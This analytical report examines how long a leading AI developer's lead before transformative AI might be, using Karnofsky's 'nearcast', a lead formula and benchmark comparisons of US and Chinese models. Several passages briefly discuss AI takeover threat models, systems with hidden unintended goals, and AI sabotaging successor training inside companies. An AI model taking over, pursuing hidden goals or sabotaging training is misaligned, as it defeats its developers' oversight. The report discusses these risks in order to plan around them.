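# How likely is a lead of six months or more in the race to transformative AI?

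## What is the nearcast, and why does it assume six months to two years?

Transformative AI (TAI) is artificial intelligence able to speed up scientific and technological progress so much that the world changes radically. Several companies are trying to build it, and anyone planning for its arrival has to guess how far ahead the leader will be. This matters mostly for safety, because a comfortable lead gives a company time to stop, test its systems and repair them. If a rival is only a few weeks behind, the leader loses first place by stopping, perhaps to a company that would not have tested at all.

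In August 2022 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), opened a series of essays with *AI strategy nearcasting*. It describes a hypothetical company that is close to developing TAI and can hold back for six to 24 months without a less careful competitor developing it first. The researchers Eli Lifland and Charlotte Siegmann later asked how plausible such a lead is.

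### How big a change "transformative" means

Open Philanthropy used the term "transformative AI" for AI that sets off a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser complains that most people who read this definition took it to mean something smaller, probably because they had heard so much talk of a "fourth industrial revolution". To correct this impression, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. The charts show a much larger change after the first industrial revolution than during the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

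Transformative AI is defined by the size of its effect, not by features that someone could look for in a laboratory. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1*, therefore describes one kind of system that would have such an effect, which he calls a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement, or PASTA. PASTA is one or more AI systems that can do essentially all the human work needed to advance science and technology. The supply of human minds, which grows slowly, now limits that work. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more of their kind, creating a feedback loop in which new ideas lead to more researchers, who produce more ideas. Karnofsky adds that PASTA need not be "artificial general intelligence"; a narrower system would be enough. He also warns that such systems might develop their own objectives in training without their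 makers noticing.

### Nearcasting

Planning for TAI is difficult because a step that helps on one theory of how events will go can do harm on another. For example, urging a careful company to go faster makes matters worse if the main danger is that companies race each other, but it may help if the main danger is that the wrong people win. Karnofsky approaches this problem with the nearcast, which is an answer to a strategic question about TAI that assumes TAI arrives in a world much like today's.

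The word "nearcast" plays on "nowcasting". The news site FiveThirtyEight ran a Now-Cast that estimated who would win an election if it were held that day, which is easier than predicting the result on the actual election day. Karnofsky thought it a bit much to imagine TAI today, but he thought it worth imagining TAI in a world otherwise similar to today's. Later analysis can start from that scenario and ask what will have changed. The scenario also focuses attention on the worlds in which TAI comes soonest, where people will have the least time to think once things start to happen. And if analysts repeat the exercise as the world changes, they can see how their conclusions change. Karnofsky would not call that a good feedback loop for learning, but the field has few others.

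He has a serious reservation about nearcasting because people are arguably quite bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He expects any nearcast to look silly in some respects with hindsight, and he considers the method far less trustworthy than good natural science. In its defence, he argues that the bad record of futurism proves less than people think, since earlier futurists seldom attached probabilities to their predictions. He also argues that some features of the future are much easier to foresee than others. For example, one can predict that the world will warm over the coming decades without knowing whether it will rain on a given day a few weeks from now.

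The six-to-24-month window doesn't fit easily into that scheme. The claim that companies will compete over TAI is like a climate prediction, but forecasting how many months will separate the first company from the second on a particular date seems much more like forecasting rain.

### The scenario

The scenario has five main properties:

- The analysis follows one AI company, Magma, which is closest to TAI.
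- Magma's leaders have good reason to believe that they can develop something like PASTA soon, say within a year. They have not already done so by accident.
- Magma gets there through "human feedback on diverse tasks". Roughly, people give a model a thumbs up when they approve of what it has done and a thumbs down when they do not, over a very wide range of tasks, until it becomes good at earning approval.
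- Magma has some room, though not unlimited room, to delay for the sake of safety.
- Little else has changed since 2022. Models still learn by trial and error, and researchers still cannot say much about what goes on inside them. AI has many new commercial uses, but it cannot yet fully automate research, and the world economy is not growing at "explosive" rates, which Karnofsky puts at more than 30% a year, very roughly ten times the rate when he wrote.

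Most of this came from Ajeya Cotra, then Karnofsky's colleague. In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, published in July 2022, she invented Magma and described its training method to argue that AI systems would more likely than not end up taking over. Her argument rests on three simplifying assumptions, one of which is that companies race forward, training the most powerful models they can without pausing before the models could defeat humanity. She made this assumption to see what would happen if nobody made a special effort, not because she was sure it was true, and left it to Karnofsky to relax it later.

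Karnofsky relaxed Cotra's scenario by assuming there would be room for delay, a more hopeful assumption than Cotra's own view. She doubted that companies would stop at the edge of the danger zone, because she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to try to race ahead and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to beat them to it.

Neither Cotra nor Karnofsky offered the scenario as a forecast. Cotra called her version very unlikely in its exact form, with TAI arriving earlier and the transition being sharper than she expected. Karnofsky also named the abruptness of the transition as a key way in which reality is likely to differ. If TAI is a year away and the world still looks ordinary, the world must become unrecognisable very quickly. He kept this assumption because it makes the problem tractable. It is easier to think about one company making one large decision about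 one very powerful system than about a company deciding many times a year whether to release something slightly more capable and dangerous than what is already on the market. He also thought that the sooner TAI came, the more events would resemble the scenario.

### Six to 24 months

Karnofsky assumes that Magma can hold a given system back for an extra six to 24 months to make it safer, with little fear that a rival will put a comparable but more dangerous one into use first. He suggests this could be because Magma has large advantages over its competitors in funding, algorithms, talent or the like, because its closest competitors are about as cautious as it is, or both.

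The first reason concerns how far behind Magma's rivals are and the second concerns how they would behave, so the time Magma has for delay can differ from its lead over the next developer. A rival three weeks behind doesn't reduce that time if it would also hold back.

According to a footnote in Karnofsky's later *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, the range means only that there "isn't much chance" of anyone deploying systems comparable to Magma's first transformative ones within that time. The scenario itself could last longer than two years, since Magma spends much of the essay trying to stay ahead. Karnofsky doesn't say how much chance counts as "much", so anyone who wants to put a probability on the assumption will have to decide.

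He also stipulates the two numbers rather than deriving them. The best argument for them is that they exclude situations in which Magma has no real choice. If Magma had no lead, holding back would only change who wins, and if its lead were unlimited, it could wait until it was confident without having to consider its competitors.

### What Magma needs the time for

Karnofsky (2022) published the alignment plan, *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, four days after the first essay, and built it around two competing risks. Action risk is the risk that Magma trains extremely powerful systems, uses them to make money or cure cancer, and discovers too late that they have unintended goals and a way to take control. Inaction risk is the risk that Magma decides not to build anything that dangerous and another developer builds it instead, possibly with less care. Delay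 reduces action risk as long as Magma uses the time well, but it increases inaction risk once a rival is close to catching up.

Some of the safety work is inherently slow. To test whether its ordinary checks can be trusted, Magma might spend a hundred times the usual effort examining AI-written code that has passed them. It might also search for unusual inputs that make a model misbehave, and train the misbehaviour away. Karnofsky notes that some of these measures need serial time, which extra staff cannot replace. Engineers can quickly patch a particular security hole that an AI system has pointed out, but writing a secure operating system takes far longer.

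The plan relies heavily on AI systems to do much of the safety research, so even six months could allow a lot of progress. *Planning for extreme AI risks*, a later essay that borrows the name Magma for a responsible developer, gives the example of AI help making research ten times faster for eight months, which would produce about six years of progress. This holds only if Magma can trust the AI systems' work, and those systems come from the same training methods that Magma is worried about.

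If the work succeeds, Magma would release its safe systems before anyone else has dangerous ones of equal power. It would use them to strengthen defences and build better safe systems, to keep its advantage. In *Nearcast based deployment problem analysis*, Magma can also seek deals with other companies, including mergers, and work with a hypothetical International AI Agency that monitors projects and presses for the shutdown of dangerous ones. The six to 24 months are therefore Magma's starting lead, which it tries to extend but may fail to.

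Karnofsky's own later remarks weaken one of his two reasons. In July 2025, when he had joined the AI company Anthropic, he gave an interview to the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, published as *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He rejects the idea that AI companies all want to slow down and are only afraid to go first. Too many of them, he says, don't want to slow down, because they don't believe in the risks or perhaps don't care, and the rest would be delighted if Anthropic stepped back. He has a large financial stake in Anthropic, which competes at the frontier, because his wife is a co-founder and its president. Still, if he is right, a cautious Magma can count on its rivals' restraint only if every developer close behind is also careful, since a single one willing to race would end the delay. Magma's time would then have to come mostly from its lead over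 them.

*Planning for extreme AI risks* doesn't guarantee its Magma a lead, and much of the plan changes as a result. Magma scales up at nearly full speed until AI has made AI research more than about three times faster. It then considers handing research over to AI systems it trusts or joining a coordinated pause. Its last resort is to slow down alone and let the others overtake it, which the essay calls "self-destruction". This option looks more attractive if Magma is already lagging than if it is among the leaders.

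### The forecasts that depend on the window

Lifland and Siegmann describe the setup similarly. Magma has more than six months but less than two years to put special safety measures in place before there is much chance of someone else deploying TAI. They also sketch a more cooperative plan, in which Magma helps other cautious developers align their systems and the leading companies agree to deploy whichever system is best aligned. They guess, very roughly, that these two steps could take from one to 36 months even in the most favourable scenarios, so even two years might not be enough.

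Lifland and Siegmann then estimate the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 25% and 56%, respectively. Their ranges, 10–50% and 42–78%, show where each expects the estimate could end up after a few months of full-time thought.

Lifland's figure is the sum of his probabilities for four routes to an AI that shares human values closely enough to run the future well. He gives 10% to theoretical insights that nobody has yet foreseen, and 5% each to a theory of agency, a makeshift method that turns out to work, and reading a model's internal workings well enough to redirect its goals. Siegmann uses a less demanding standard, that Magma's systems end up doing what their operators intend. She puts the chance that this happens by default at 10–60%. If it doesn't, she gives Magma a 50% chance of having useful AI assistants, a 50–90% chance of fixing the problem with them,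 and a 10% chance of fixing it without them. Combining the midpoints by hand gives about 61%, close to the 56% from her own model.

Both numbers assume that Magma has a window of six to 24 months, and neither estimates how likely that is. To turn 25% into an overall forecast, Lifland would also need to estimate how likely a window of less than six months is, how likely one of more than two years is, and how Magma would do in each case. He remarks that he might be significantly more pessimistic without the nearcast's conditions, which include a Magma that takes alignment fairly seriously. The less likely the six-to-24-month window is, the less useful 25% is as a guide to the real prospects.

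Lifland and Siegmann's first question for further research is how plausible the nearcast's assumptions are, such as how likely it is that Magma will have more than six months before another actor develops TAI. They suggest in one sentence that the time will probably be either shorter than six months or longer than two years, because companies will either cooperate or compete and spy. Their question also uses a different endpoint from Karnofsky's, which is when a rival deploys a comparable system. A cautious rival might develop such a system many months before deploying it.

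## What exactly counts as a lead?

Suppose Magma finishes a system one month before a cautious rival finishes a comparable one. Magma deploys immediately, while the rival tests for a year first. Magma's lead is one month if measured at development, as Lifland and Siegmann do, and 13 months if measured at deployment, as Karnofsky does. Other choices, such as whether to measure the lead in time or ability, can change the answer just as much.

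### Months and ability

A lead is the number of months between the leader reaching a given capability and the next developer reaching it. A capability gap is the difference in ability between two developers' best systems on a single date. If Magma's best system has just scored 60 on a test and its nearest rival's scores 48, the gap is 12 points. That gap gives Magma a six-month lead if the rival gains two points a month, but only a three-month lead if the rival gains four.

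If the lead stays fixed in months, faster progress widens the capability gap. A developer six months behind trails by 12 points when everyone gains two points a month, and by 24 when everyone gains four. Both measures matter to Magma, because slow safety work takes months regardless of the gap, and the gap affects whether Magma's systems could hold off a rival's dangerous ones.

People usually measure a lead by counting the months between the leader reaching a capability and a rival matching it. Magma needs to know how long the rival will take to reach what Magma has now, which is the same number only if the rival improves as fast as Magma did. A rival that matches Magma's January system in June is five months behind by the first measure. If it is now improving twice as fast as Magma did over those months, it will reach Magma's June system in two and a half months.

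The nearcast is also about the lead when TAI is close, and a company that is a year ahead today may have no lead by then. It could use up its lead by slowing its capability work to do safety work, which people call "burning the lead". Doing this early usually isn't worth it, because a company can learn only so much from weak systems about the dangerous ones that come later.

Measuring a lead also requires a finish line. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, has published the objection that AI competition has none. The nearcast assumes that the finish line is TAI, but that line is blurry. Anthropic tries to draw a similar line for automated research in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It will consider its models to have crossed the line if they could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive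 cost, or if AI progress doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looked likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". If a company can't date its own crossing to within a few months, nobody can reliably say whether it crossed six months before its rival.

### Having a system, using it and knowing who else has one

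Rankings of public models can miss the real leader. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that in August 2026 Anthropic had a stronger model, "Model 2", that it did not plan to release. OpenAI was slowing the release of its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. A comparison of the products on sale that month would have left out both models, so the true lead could have been longer or shorter than the public one. A company can also continue development while holding back a release. One analyst told Axios that if the other companies slowed down and Anthropic did not pause internally, Anthropic would most likely reach human-level general AI first.

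Karnofsky's window closes when a rival deploys its system, and "deploys" has to include heavy use inside the rival company. Anthropic plans for the danger that AI systems could make a later catastrophe more likely through sabotage. It expects this danger to arise first inside the major AI companies, where such systems could tamper with the training of their successors. A careless rival could therefore close Magma's window without selling its system, and Magma might not notice.

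A lead is of little use to a company that doesn't know it has one. Magma might be nine months ahead but hurry because it believes it is only two months ahead. Or it might wrongly believe it is nine months ahead, plan a long delay, and find that a rival has deployed in the third month.

Anthropic's promise to delay now depends partly on its competitors. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older version of the policy required Anthropic to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under the new version, if Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one, it will hold back until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead",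 but Anthropic does not specify how many months that is.

Under these terms, a real but unproven lead does not oblige Anthropic to delay, although the company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. It also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether the conditions hold. In passages Axios quotes from Anthropic's August risk report, the company is less confident than before even in its assessment of its own Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. Assessing a rival's unreleased model from outside must be harder still.

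### Adding up the available time

Available time is how long Magma can delay before a rival is likely to deploy a similar, less safe system. For a single rival it comes to

**A = L + C − S**

Here A is the available time in months, counted from the day Magma could deploy its own system. L is the rival's lag if it gets no help from Magma's work. C is how long the rival waits, out of caution or by agreement, once it has a comparable system. S is how many months the rival saves by copying or stealing Magma's work. L and C match Karnofsky's two reasons for expecting room to delay, and S accounts for the spying that Lifland and Siegmann had in mind.

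If a rival is nine months behind, would deploy without waiting, and copies or steals enough to save five months (L = 9, C = 0, S = 5), Magma has 9 + 0 − 5 = 4 months to work on safety. If a rival is only two months behind but copies nothing and will test its system for six months before deploying it (L = 2, C = 6, S = 0), Magma has 2 + 6 − 0 = 8 months. Magma has twice as long in the second case despite its much smaller lead, and only the second case falls within Karnofsky's window.

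An outsider would observe a lead of L − S rather than L, because a rival's progress already includes whatever it has copied. In the first case, the observed lead is four months. Someone who estimates L from past gaps between companies and then subtracts a few months for espionage is therefore counting copying twice, unless they expect more theft than in the past.

S can't be larger than L, since nobody can steal a finished system before it exists. A thief who takes the model weights (the trained numbers that let anyone who has them run the model) on the day Magma finishes saves all of L. Only C remains, and a company willing to steal the weights seems unlikely to spend long on tests.

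The three quantities also affect one another. If Magma keeps a finished system on its servers for eight months, spies have that long to get at it, so S tends to rise as Magma waits. Suppose the rival saves half a month for every month of Magma's delay. A lag of nine months then shrinks to six, because after six months the rival has done six months of work and saved another three. The argument in Lawfare makes the stronger claim that AI knowledge leaks so quickly through copying, reverse engineering and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs) that racing ahead often speeds competitors up.

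C depends on what the rival expects Magma to do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described company leaders coming to agree that AI progress may soon require a slowdown, though none of them could risk slowing down alone. A rival that would wait six months if it trusted Magma to wait too might wait less than a week if it didn't.

### Ahead of whom?

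Every rival has its own L, C and S, and the smallest total is how long Magma has. Suppose the second company is two months behind but would wait a year, for a total of 14 months. The third is eight months behind, would save one month by copying and would not wait at all, for a total of seven. Magma then has seven months, and the limit comes from the third company, so Magma's lead over the second company is not enough to work it out.

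Karnofsky worries only about a *less safe* system, so Magma can ignore any rival whose system is at least as safe as its own when measuring its lead. But Magma then has to judge how careful each competitor is, which may be harder than judging how advanced it is.

In politics, the rival is more often a country. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that it hoped democracies could "secure a commanding lead by 2028" and avoid a neck-and-neck race with the Chinese Communist Party. Anthropic has a commercial interest in policies that hold back foreign competitors. This kind of lead is the gap between the best developer in a democracy and the best one in China. An American company could be a year ahead of China's best developer but only three weeks ahead of another American company. If that second company were reckless, the first would have only three weeks before it caught up.

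Publishing an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, creates many possible rivals at once. The relevant lag is therefore the time until someone publishes a comparable model. After that, C is close to zero, because at least one of the thousands of users will not wait, and the publisher cannot recall the copies even if it agrees to.

The answer also depends on who is delaying. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts plans for safety work by how much political will they require. He assumes about ten years with strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures the time, and two to nine months if a leading company relies on its own lead. He calls all of these lead time, but the ten years would come from an agreement to go slowly, not from the second-place developer being ten years behind, so this report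 counts them as available time. The figures are planning assumptions, not measurements, but the range for a company by itself extends both below and above six months.

### Some harder cases

A rival may be ahead in only one domain, such as drug design, while Magma is ahead in everything else. PASTA has to automate research in general, so a lead in drug design does not put the rival first, though a lead in AI research might. Anthropic lists energy, robotics and weapons development among the fields where automated research could upset the balance of power, but for now it tests only for automated AI research, partly because automating AI research could by itself quickly bring about automation in the other fields. L is therefore best measured in AI research. A rival that excels only at hacking is still behind on this measure, but its skill should be counted in the formula as a larger S.

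Another rival might reach TAI but be unable to afford to run it widely. Since TAI is defined by its effect on the world, a system too expensive to use does not yet fully count. Anthropic's threshold for replacing its researchers similarly requires the models to do the work at no more than five times the competitive cost. Suppose the rival matches Magma's abilities after three months, but at fifty times the competitive cost. If costs fall tenfold in a year, the rival will need another 12 months to get down to five times, so Magma's lead is three months if only abilities count and 15 if cost counts too. The longer figure is right for broad economic use, but Magma should plan around the shorter one, because the rival could use its limited computing power to run a few copies that look for ways to make the system cheaper, and a few copies may also be enough to do serious harm.

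Finally, two leaders might be level with each other and a year ahead of everyone else. Neither leads the other, so the answer to Lifland and Siegmann's question is zero months. On Karnofsky's version, the lead could be anything from zero, if neither trusts the other, to a year. If the two agree to wait ten months and keep their word, each has ten months. If they agree to wait two years, each still has only a year, assuming no theft, because a third developer catches up then.

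If Anthropic were tied with one competitor, its promise to delay when it is in the lead would not apply. Under a separate promise, if every competitor at the frontier can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, Anthropic would delay until its own precautions were at least as good. If the other leader were careless, neither promise would require Anthropic to wait, even if the rest of the field were a year behind.

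## How large are the leads between AI developers now?

Judging by released models, the field in late 2026 looks much like the last case above. OpenAI and Anthropic are within about two months of each other on a general measure of ability, and most other developers are further behind. Estimates of how far the best Chinese models trail the leaders range from a few weeks to about nine months. Karnofsky's window starts at six months, so whether the lead over Chinese developers falls within it depends on which estimate is right.

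### Putting every model on one scale

Most attempts to measure a lead start from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. The best models tend to score close to full marks on a benchmark within one to three years, according to *Interpreting ECI* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The benchmark can then no longer separate those models, so Epoch AI combines dozens of benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

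Examiners use a similar method to compare students who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The expected score is

**score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))**

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.2, a model ten index points better should score 88%, and a model twenty points better should score 98%. Each ten-point gain is the same size on the index, but the first raises the benchmark score by 38 percentage points and the second by only 10. Epoch chooses the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores. Because some models have been tested on both older and newer benchmarks, GPT-4 and a model from 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if few benchmarks suit both.

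Epoch set the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch also refits the whole index as results come in, which can change the scores of existing models. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 in Epoch's May 2026 data and 161.7 in the September data, a change equivalent to about two months of progress.

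### From points to months

Epoch found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this ability had been improving by six points a year. At the newer rate, a six-month lead is a gap of seven points.

Another way to measure the lead is to compare dates directly instead of using the trend. For each day from 2023 to December 2025, Epoch calculated how long it had been since the best US model available was no better than that day's best Chinese model, counting scores within one point as a tie. The lag averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. It was longest just before May 2024, when a Chinese model first overtook GPT-4, which was then 14 months old. Every frontier model during this period was American.

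Epoch has made a similar comparison for open-weight models, which trailed the best closed models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months between January and May 2026. These lags need not match the Chinese one, even though nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight. The best open model was not always Chinese (Meta's Llama 3.1 outscored every Chinese model on the index when it came out in July 2024), and Epoch used different rules for ties in the two comparisons.

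The tie rule also explains why Epoch reports a lag of only four months in 2026, even though the average gap was eight points. At 14 or 15 points a year, eight points should take between six and seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

Most of the discrepancy comes from how Epoch handles uncertainty. It resamples the benchmark results many times and refits the index each time. If an open model beats a closed one in at least 5% of these samples, Epoch counts it as having caught up, even if the closed model is probably better. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months.

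The rest probably comes from the frontier moving in jumps. Moonshot, a Beijing start-up, released its open model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. It scores 151.0 on the September figures. Google had passed that level five months earlier, on 18 November 2025, with Gemini 3 Pro at 153.1. K2.6 was also 7.5 points behind the best model at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro, which is six and a half months of progress at the trend rate. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap widened to 10.7 points, or nine months of progress, although the lag by date had grown by only three days.

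For Magma, the gap in points is usually the more useful of the two, because it gives a rough idea of how long the rival will need to catch up.

### Why a company's lag jumps around

A forum analysis from early 2026 used a trend of about 15 points a year to work out how far each company's best released model had been behind the frontier. These are the smallest and largest lags it found, in months:

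| Developer | Smallest lag | Largest lag |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −1.6 (Dec 2024) | 5.7 (Sep 2024) |
| Google DeepMind | −0.6 (May 2024) | 7.2 (May 2024) |
| xAI | 1.0 (Jul 2025) | 11.5 (Apr 2025) |
| Anthropic | 1.2 (Feb 2025) | 7.1 (Feb 2025) |
| DeepSeek | 1.8 (Jan 2025) | 11.9 (Dec 2024) |
| Alibaba | 3.3 (Jul 2025) | 10.0 (Apr 2025) |
| Mistral | 4.6 (Jul 2024) | 17.8 (Feb 2026) |
| Meta | 5.0 (Jul 2024) | 19.5 (Feb 2026) |

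A negative lag means that the company was ahead of the trend line.

Between releases, a company's best public model stays the same while the frontier advances, so its lag grows by a month every month and then drops at the next release. Anthropic's lag was at its largest, 7.1 months, just before it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and at its smallest, 1.2 months, just after. DeepSeek's lag fell from 11.9 months to 1.8 over two releases, V3 in late December 2024 and R1 in January 2025.

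Anthropic's researchers had made the six months of progress gradually, on models that nobody outside the company could test. Two equally capable companies could therefore seem months apart if one released a model in January and the other in June. An estimate made on the day a trailing company releases a model understates how far behind it is, and that is also when most people ask about the gap.

### Eight months behind, or nearly level?

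In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier and similar in capability to GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

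The choice of tests accounts for the difference. On a public test based on a mathematics competition, V4 Pro scored 97%, against 92% for Opus 4.6. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI wrote and has kept private, V4 Pro scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. V4 Pro also did much worse than both American models on hacking challenges and on a partly private set of abstract puzzles. A developer can train a model on public tests, or on material that closely resembles them, but not on questions it has never seen. CAISI's findings call for some caution because it belongs to a government that sees China as a rival, but it committed to its set of tests before it had the results.

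Epoch's index shows a similar gap for V4 Pro, which scores 149.2, just under GPT-5, a model eight and a half months older. So CAISI's estimate of eight months and Epoch's of four conflict less than they seem to. CAISI assessed a single Chinese model, partly on private tests, while Epoch assessed the best open model available each day, with a generous rule for ties.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, found the United States and China almost level. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). Opus's score of 1,503 looks like an Elo-style rating, which is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers. If so, the 2.7% lead is about 40 points, and people would prefer Opus's answer about 56% of the time.

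But a percentage of such a rating means very little, because adding 1,000 points to every model's score would shrink the lead to 1.6% without making any model better or worse. Votes may also understate differences between the best models, since two strong models can both answer an everyday question well but differ greatly on a week-long research task.

Bloomberg Intelligence also measures the gap as a percentage. It put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, as ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reported in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*. This is reasonable evidence that the gap was closing, but we can't convert 6% into months without knowing how fast the scores rise.

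### The dispute over Kimi K3

The Chinese developer Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was by far the largest open-weight model yet. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on tests of front-end (user interface) coding. Until then, US companies and officials had taken comfort in estimates that China was six to 12 months behind. Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) reported that analysts now thought K3 could bring China within "weeks" of the US.

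The pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) examined the claim the day after the launch in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*. Moonshot had published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. However, 24 of the 35 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or the handling of very long documents, and they included little serious mathematics.

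K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's. scaling01 preferred Epoch's index because Artificial Analysis chooses its weights by hand and gives 58% of the total to agent tasks and short coding problems. Epoch uses the scores to infer how difficult and informative each benchmark is. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, K3 still scored lower than GPT-5.2 Pro, which is seven months older.

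These early figures relied on an estimate of 155.5 for K3's ECI score, which was slightly too low. Epoch's September data put K3 at 157.3. That is 5.2 points below Fable 5, equivalent to 4.4 months of progress, and the lag by date is also 4.4 months. K3 was a real advance for Moonshot, but American developers still led.

The gap was wider in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI tested K3 together and published the results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). On 41 tasks that required turning a known flaw in Chrome into a working attack, K3 never ran code of its own choosing on the target, while the best American models did so on 20 tasks on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

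Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that AISI had earlier estimated that open models in general were four to seven months behind in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. The size of the gap depended on the task.

All these lags are backward-looking. scaling01 also tried to estimate how long Chinese developers would take to match Claude Mythos Preview, an American model that Anthropic announced in April 2026. The estimate was about nine months based on Moonshot's own trend and 11 months based on the trend for the best Chinese models. This is the kind of lead Magma needs to know, and it is about twice as long as the backward-looking figure for K3. It is also much less certain, because it assumes that each trend continues.

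### The leaders in December 2026

Epoch's data from 1 September 2026 cover all the main developers. The last column converts each gap into months at 14 points a year.

| Developer | Best released model | ECI | Months behind Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | – |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 0.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 4.4 |
| Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 4.6 |
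| Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 | 5.2 |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 5.4 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 | 155.2 | 6.3 |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 6.3 |

At that point a Chinese developer was narrowly in third place, so the US lead over China was the lead of two American companies over everyone else, including Google, xAI and Meta.

OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra, which scored 166 on the index. Claude Fable 5.1 had 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A two-point lead corresponds to less than two months of progress. Astra also set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but it scored 164 on the software version, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. If L is best measured in AI research, which involves a lot of programming, it is hard to say that OpenAI was ahead at all.

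Both companies have since released newer versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and AI self-improvement, but found it weak at software engineering. The paper described Fable 5.2 as clever but expensive, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon as an impressive improvement but still overrated.

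xAI is further back by its owner's own account. Elon Musk said in November that the company's forthcoming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5, which is not even Anthropic's best model. He expected Grok 5 to overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months, but by then Anthropic may have released something better.

Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached the level of one closed American model within 93 days, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). But it trails the best closed models by 11 or 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 had come third in July. That suggests the Americans have widened their lead again since the summer. Epoch's scores also suggest this, because the unchanged K3 went from 4.4 months behind Fable 5 to roughly seven months behind Astra.

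Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind, partly because of chip controls, according to Ahmed (2026), *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. A Mozilla report put the lag for Chinese open-weight models at just four months (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

### Tests on which one model is far ahead

A general index can hide a large lead in one kind of work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. In November 2026, Anthropic published a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, compared with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In October 2025, when the index was new, the best agent scored 2.5%.

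Fable 5.2's lead over GPT-6 Astra may be only about five months, even though it scored about twice as high. On the logistic curve that Epoch uses, going from 21% to 41.3% takes about two-fifths as much improvement as going from 2.5% to 21%. That earlier rise took roughly a year, and the five-month estimate assumes the same pace. The comparison also did not include the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, and it came from Fable 5.2's developer.

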